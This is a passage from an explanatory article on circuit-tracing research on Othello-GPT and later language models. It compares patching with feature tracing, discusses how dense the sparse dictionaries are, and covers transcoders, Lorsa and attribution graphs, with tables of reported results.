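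Patching can also find both inputs if the researcher runs it in the other direction. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, compares noising, which starts from a normal run and removes parts, with denoising, which starts from a corrupted run and restores them. If a and b both start at 0, restoring either one changes c from 0 to 1, so denoising identifies both. Denoising fails on AND gates, where restoring one input doesn't change the output, but noising can identify those inputs. The paper therefore uses both methods and compares the results.

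They also found that in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing sentences with the right name, the inputs to OR gates came almost exclusively from components with the same function. This kind of redundancy makes self-repair possible, and He and colleagues report plenty of redundancy in their own model.

### Tracing first, then intervening

He and colleagues report no interventions to test their circuits. Kamath and colleagues tested several of theirs besides the "Aunt Sally" one. In one case they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and it answered "Yes". Their trace pointed to two groups of heads, one that attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits and another that does so when it doesn't. When they strengthened a "red" feature and weakened a "yellow" one in the inputs to these heads, the first group attended less to "banana", the second attended more, and the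 answer changed to "No".

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, likewise trace circuits from a single run without patching, but then use patching to check them. They removed some of the signals they had traced and often saw a measurable change in the model's performance. Removing them hardly changed the residual stream, whose cosine similarity to its original value was nearly 0.99 (1 would mean the same direction), so the model stayed close to its normal state. Their circuits also overlapped heavily with those from several patching methods.

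Used this way, patching takes few runs, because the researcher tests only the few links that the trace has already identified. For the board-state circuit in Othello-GPT, three runs would be enough to remove each of L2A474's top three contributors in turn and measure how far L2A474's activation falls. If it barely fell, the first explanation to check would be that the many other contributors with similar meanings were keeping it active.

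## How was the work received, and what became of it?

In March 2024, a month after the paper appeared, Anthropic's interpretability team listed it among recent outside work likely to interest its readers. The team had reservations about the dictionaries, on which every traced circuit depends. Each dictionary used an average of about 60 to 100 active features at once to represent activations of only 128 numbers. In the team's experience, features in such dense dictionaries tend to have mixed meanings when they are weakly active. The team suggested training sparser dictionaries, which might give clearer circuits that better explain the effects of ablations.

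The team also wanted tests of specificity and sensitivity. Specificity is how often a feature's label is true when the feature is active, and sensitivity is how often the feature is active when its label is true. The paper's labels establish neither, because they are based only on each feature's strongest activations. For example, the label for L0A622, "current move is f-1", is based on 2,048 board states. With 60 playable squares, about 20,000 of the 1.2 million board states should follow a move at f-1, so those 2,048 are roughly the top tenth. The feature could be inactive for many of the others, or weakly active after very different moves. Othello is well suited to these tests because a program can compute the true board after every move.

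### How dense should an Othello dictionary be?

He and colleagues had already described the density as a weakness. They wrote that their sparsity penalty may have been too small, and that about 75% of the features in each dictionary were dead, never activating on 50,000 inputs. That leaves roughly 256 working features per dictionary, of which a quarter to two-fifths were active at any moment. In some of the later MLP dictionaries, close to 128 features were active. Near-perfect reconstruction is then weak evidence of having found anything, because any 128 independent directions can reproduce any activation exactly if the weights can be positive or negative.

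They attributed the density mostly to the game. A language model's dictionary might have 10 to 20 active features for a layer of width 512, but an Othello model has to track the whole board at every move, and the board fills up as the game goes on.

Later dictionaries suggest that this is partly right. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight types of sparse autoencoder on the original Othello-GPT. They picked the best version of each type using scores for how well it captured the board and preserved the model's activations and predictions. These versions averaged 219 active features for a width of 512, or 43%, compared with 47% to 78% for He and colleagues' dictionaries.

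However, much sparser dictionaries can work in the early layers. For a UCLA master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) trained a model with the same width and number of layers on a 6×6 board. In the first five layers, its transcoders had 10 to 30 active features per move, and replacing any one of those layers' MLPs with its transcoder barely changed the model's accuracy. In the last layer, the transcoder had 228 active features. The comparison is loose because the smaller board needs fewer features and Zhang's dictionaries were eight times as large. It still suggests that the task caused the density He and colleagues saw in their last layers, and that the training caused at least part of the density in their early layers.

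### All types of features, or all features?

He et al. claim to have found "all types" of features known from probing, which requires only one example of each type. This is a weaker claim than having found all the features, since the board state alone amounts to 192 facts, three for each square.

Another researcher tested the stronger claim in early 2024, using a different Othello model and a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the residual stream after layer 6. Linear probes could identify 180 of the 192 facts well, and the researcher checked whether any single feature could do the same. A feature qualified if it had a more than 90% chance of being more active in a random position where the fact was true than in one where it was false. Only 9 facts had such a feature, all about whether a square was empty. Trying earlier layers and separate encoder and decoder weights raised the number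 to 33.

The two results are compatible because the studies searched different parts of the model and used different criteria. He and colleagues had a dictionary for every module, so they could find a feature in whichever module produced it. They also accepted a feature if its strongest activations had something in common, whereas the 9-of-180 test required one feature to track one square across all positions. L2A474, the central feature in their board-state circuit, represents six squares together. It would probably fail as a detector for any one of them, because it need not be strongly active when only that square matches.

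*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) separated these two questions with two scores. Both use F1, which combines how often a detector is right when it fires with how many of the true cases it catches. The coverage score takes the best single feature for each fact about who owns a square and averages their F1 scores. The reconstruction score uses 1,000 games to find features that are right about some square at least 95% of the time, then uses all of them together to fill in the discs in 1,000 new games.

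The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries on the original Othello-GPT. The best results were:

| Method | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be much lower than reconstruction when no single feature detects a square's state reliably but several together do. Suppose a feature is active only when c-2, d-3 and e-4 all hold the opponent's discs, which happens in 20% of the positions where c-2 does. It never falsely detects an opponent's disc on c-2, but it misses 80% of them, so its F1 for c-2 is only 0.33. If four other features cover the remaining cases without false positives, the five together identify c-2 perfectly.

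A good dictionary contains most of the board, but often as combinations of squares. The sparsity penalty encourages this because one feature for a common pattern is penalized less than three features for its parts. It is also unclear how high coverage should be, because the model itself may work with patterns. But combinations make the nodes harder to read in circuit tracing than the single-fact nodes that He and colleagues wanted.

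None of these scores comes from their dictionaries, which nobody seems to have tested in this way.

### Deeper features are harder to describe

Zhang measured how many features have a precise description. For each one, a program built a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions about the game that predicts whether the feature is active. It could choose from about 700 facts, such as which squares are occupied, which discs have just flipped and what the last few moves were. The table gives the share of features that a tree predicted almost perfectly, with an F1 above 0.99:

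| Layer | Transcoders | Residual-stream autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1% | 35.8% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 28.2% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| 3 | 4.9% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 6.8% |

A circuit is hard to interpret when its features are, and Zhang concludes that tracing complete circuits through this model is "currently impossible". The thesis does not cite He and colleagues, but the trend is relevant to their choice of examples. All three circuits they work through end in layer 1 or 2, while the feature they failed to explain, L4M319, is in layer 4.

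The fall to 1.8% depends heavily on the threshold. When the threshold is an F1 of 0.90, trees describe 71% of the transcoder features in the last layer, though many are too deep for a person to follow. The result also depends on the list of facts, which Zhang describes as including the number and distribution of legal moves, without mentioning whether each square is legal. If that fact was missing, a feature like L5M733, "b-3 is legal", might need a long list of questions about discs in every direction, even though a person can state its meaning in three words. Zhang also blames the list for many of the failures. Even a combination of 100 trees could not reach 0.90 for 13% of the transcoder features and 20% of the autoencoder features.

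In the thesis, Zhang also changed individual features and measured the effect on the model's predictions, which the 2024 paper had not done. One test swapped the activations of two layer 0 features, one for a move at square 32 and the other for a move at square 18. The probability of moves that were legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the probability of a move that was legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%. In another test, Zhang switched off nine layer 4 features for an opponent's disc on one square. The probability of a move that would be legal only without that disc rose from 0.02% to 7.4%, but doing the same in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. All six tests used the same game, so they show that the model can use such features, but not how often it does.

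### What the team dropped and kept

The Fudan team soon dropped ADC, whose links change with the neurons' gates. In the transcoders that Ge and colleagues used instead, the activation of feature j is

fⱼ = ReLU(Σᵢ kᵢⱼ fᵢ + constants)

where kᵢⱼ is the product of feature j's encoder weights and feature i's direction, with normalisation held fixed. If kᵢⱼ is 0.6 and feature i has an activation of 2, it contributes 1.2, whatever else is active. The transcoder still has a non-linear step, but it comes after the contributions have been added up, and it only decides whether feature j is active at all. In an ordinary MLP, the non-linear step happens inside hundreds of neurons between the two features.

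Fixed links between features make it easier to apply a finding from one input to others. If one feature strongly activated another in one sentence, it will contribute just as much to the second feature in any other sentence where it is equally active, although other features may counteract it.

The team kept the OV and QK rules and continued to decompose everything written to the residual stream, but moved from Othello to GPT-2 Small, as it had intended from the start. The new dictionaries were far sparser for their size, with at most 127 active features in an attention dictionary for a width of 768. That fits the claim that language needs fewer features at once than Othello, though the team had also improved its training.

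Ge and colleagues also measured how much of a feature its circuit explained, which the earlier paper never reported. Once every link is linear, the target's activation equals the sum of the contributions from the graph's starting points, such as the word embeddings. Deleting nodes and adding up the remaining contributions therefore gives the share that a smaller circuit explains, without any ablation. Their algorithm deletes weak nodes as it works backwards, so that a node's contribution excludes effects that pass through deleted nodes. On 20 prompts, this preserved more of the model's output than deleting all the weak nodes at the end.

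Features can reveal differences between prompts that a circuit of attention heads does not show. GPT-2 predicts "Mary" at the end of the prompt about Mary and John going to the store, whichever of the two names comes first. Earlier work had treated the two orderings as the same problem, and both involve the same heads, but Ge and colleagues found that the features differ. When "Mary" comes after "and", the model uses a feature for the second item in a pair. When "Mary" comes first, it uses a feature for a name that seems central to the text.

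The transcoders increase linearity but only approximate the MLPs they replace, capturing between 73% and 94% of the variation in the MLP outputs, depending on the layer. The circuits also leave out the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, which have no interpretation but affect the model's predictions. Attention patterns remain fixed at their values for one input, and the authors say that the circuits may not generalise to others. They describe the score as a causal effect, but it measures effects inside the linear graph and does not establish that the original model would respond to a change in the same way.

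The team then turned to attention, and in 2025 it introduced Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), which replaces an attention layer with many simpler heads, only a few of which are active at each token. In August of that year it reported that attention outputs mostly occupy a subspace with fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Dictionary features that start training outside this subspace tend to stay dead. This may account for some of the dead features in the Othello attention dictionaries, but the MLP dictionaries had just as many. In 2026 the team built complete replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B, a language model much larger than Othello-GPT, with sparse transcoders in place of the MLPs and Lorsa in place of the attention layers.

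### Uptake outside the team

The clearest direct influence was on a small project described in a later forum post, whose author cited He and colleagues and called the project essentially an update of patch-free dictionary work. The author trained a three-layer model on 6×6 Othello, with transcoders for the MLPs, and calculated the links between features from the weights alone. Tracing could therefore start from a predicted move, which it did in none of the 2024 paper's examples. One path to the corner A1 led back to a feature for A1 being empty, A2 holding the opponent's disc and A3 holding the mover's own, which makes A1 a legal move. Links based only on weights show which features could affect each other, but not which ones did in a particular game, and the author left patching tests for later.

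Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, are much closer to the Fudan team's approach than to patching. They trace contributions between sparse features on one prompt, using a form of transcoder for the MLPs and holding attention patterns fixed. Kamath and colleagues later extended the graphs to attention scores, which they split into contributions from feature pairs, as the Fudan team had done. The March 2024 commentary shows that Anthropic's researchers knew the Othello paper, but it doesn't establish that their method came from it.

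Anthropic's researchers were already working along similar lines. In an experiment described in the same update, they gave the model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the output, as estimated from the gradient. A basketball feature scored highest. More than one group also worked on transcoders. Zhang credits them to Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, whose paper appeared in June 2024, a month after the one by Ge and colleagues.

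### Were the neurons readable all along?

He and colleagues built dictionaries because they expected individual neurons to have mixed meanings. Research on the original Othello-GPT has since made that less certain. As Cao and colleagues recount, Lin and colleagues (2024) found a neuron in an early MLP that fires after a move traps a disc and then updates the model's representation of the board to flip it. He and colleagues had traced the same kind of operation through three attention features to L1M379. Singh and colleagues (2025) fitted decision trees to individual neurons, and trees at most four levels deep predicted nearly half the neurons in layer 5 fairly well.

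Zhang argues that dictionaries still do better. According to the thesis, the trees for raw neurons reach an R² of about 0.8 at best because the neurons mix several features, while many dictionary features exceed an F1 of 0.99. But R² measures how well a tree predicts the strength of an activation, while F1 here measures only how well it predicts whether the feature is on or off. The boards and models also differ, and very few features in Zhang's last layer exceed 0.99.

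One of the researchers behind the coverage and reconstruction scores later made a more direct comparison by applying both scores to the MLP neurons of the original Othello-GPT. The neurons did surprisingly well, though dictionaries were still better at reconstructing the board. The findings of Shone and Dunlap and of Cammarata, described earlier, raise the same doubt about language models.

The answer matters for tracing because an MLP, like a transcoder, consists of a matrix, a non-linear step and another matrix. Ge and colleagues point this out, and say that a transcoder differs in having sparse, interpretable units. A neuron's input is also a sum of contributions from the residual stream, and these links do not depend on other neurons' gates. If enough neurons turn out to be readable, researchers could trace circuits through the MLP itself, without training a transcoder or introducing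 approximation error by replacing the MLP with one.
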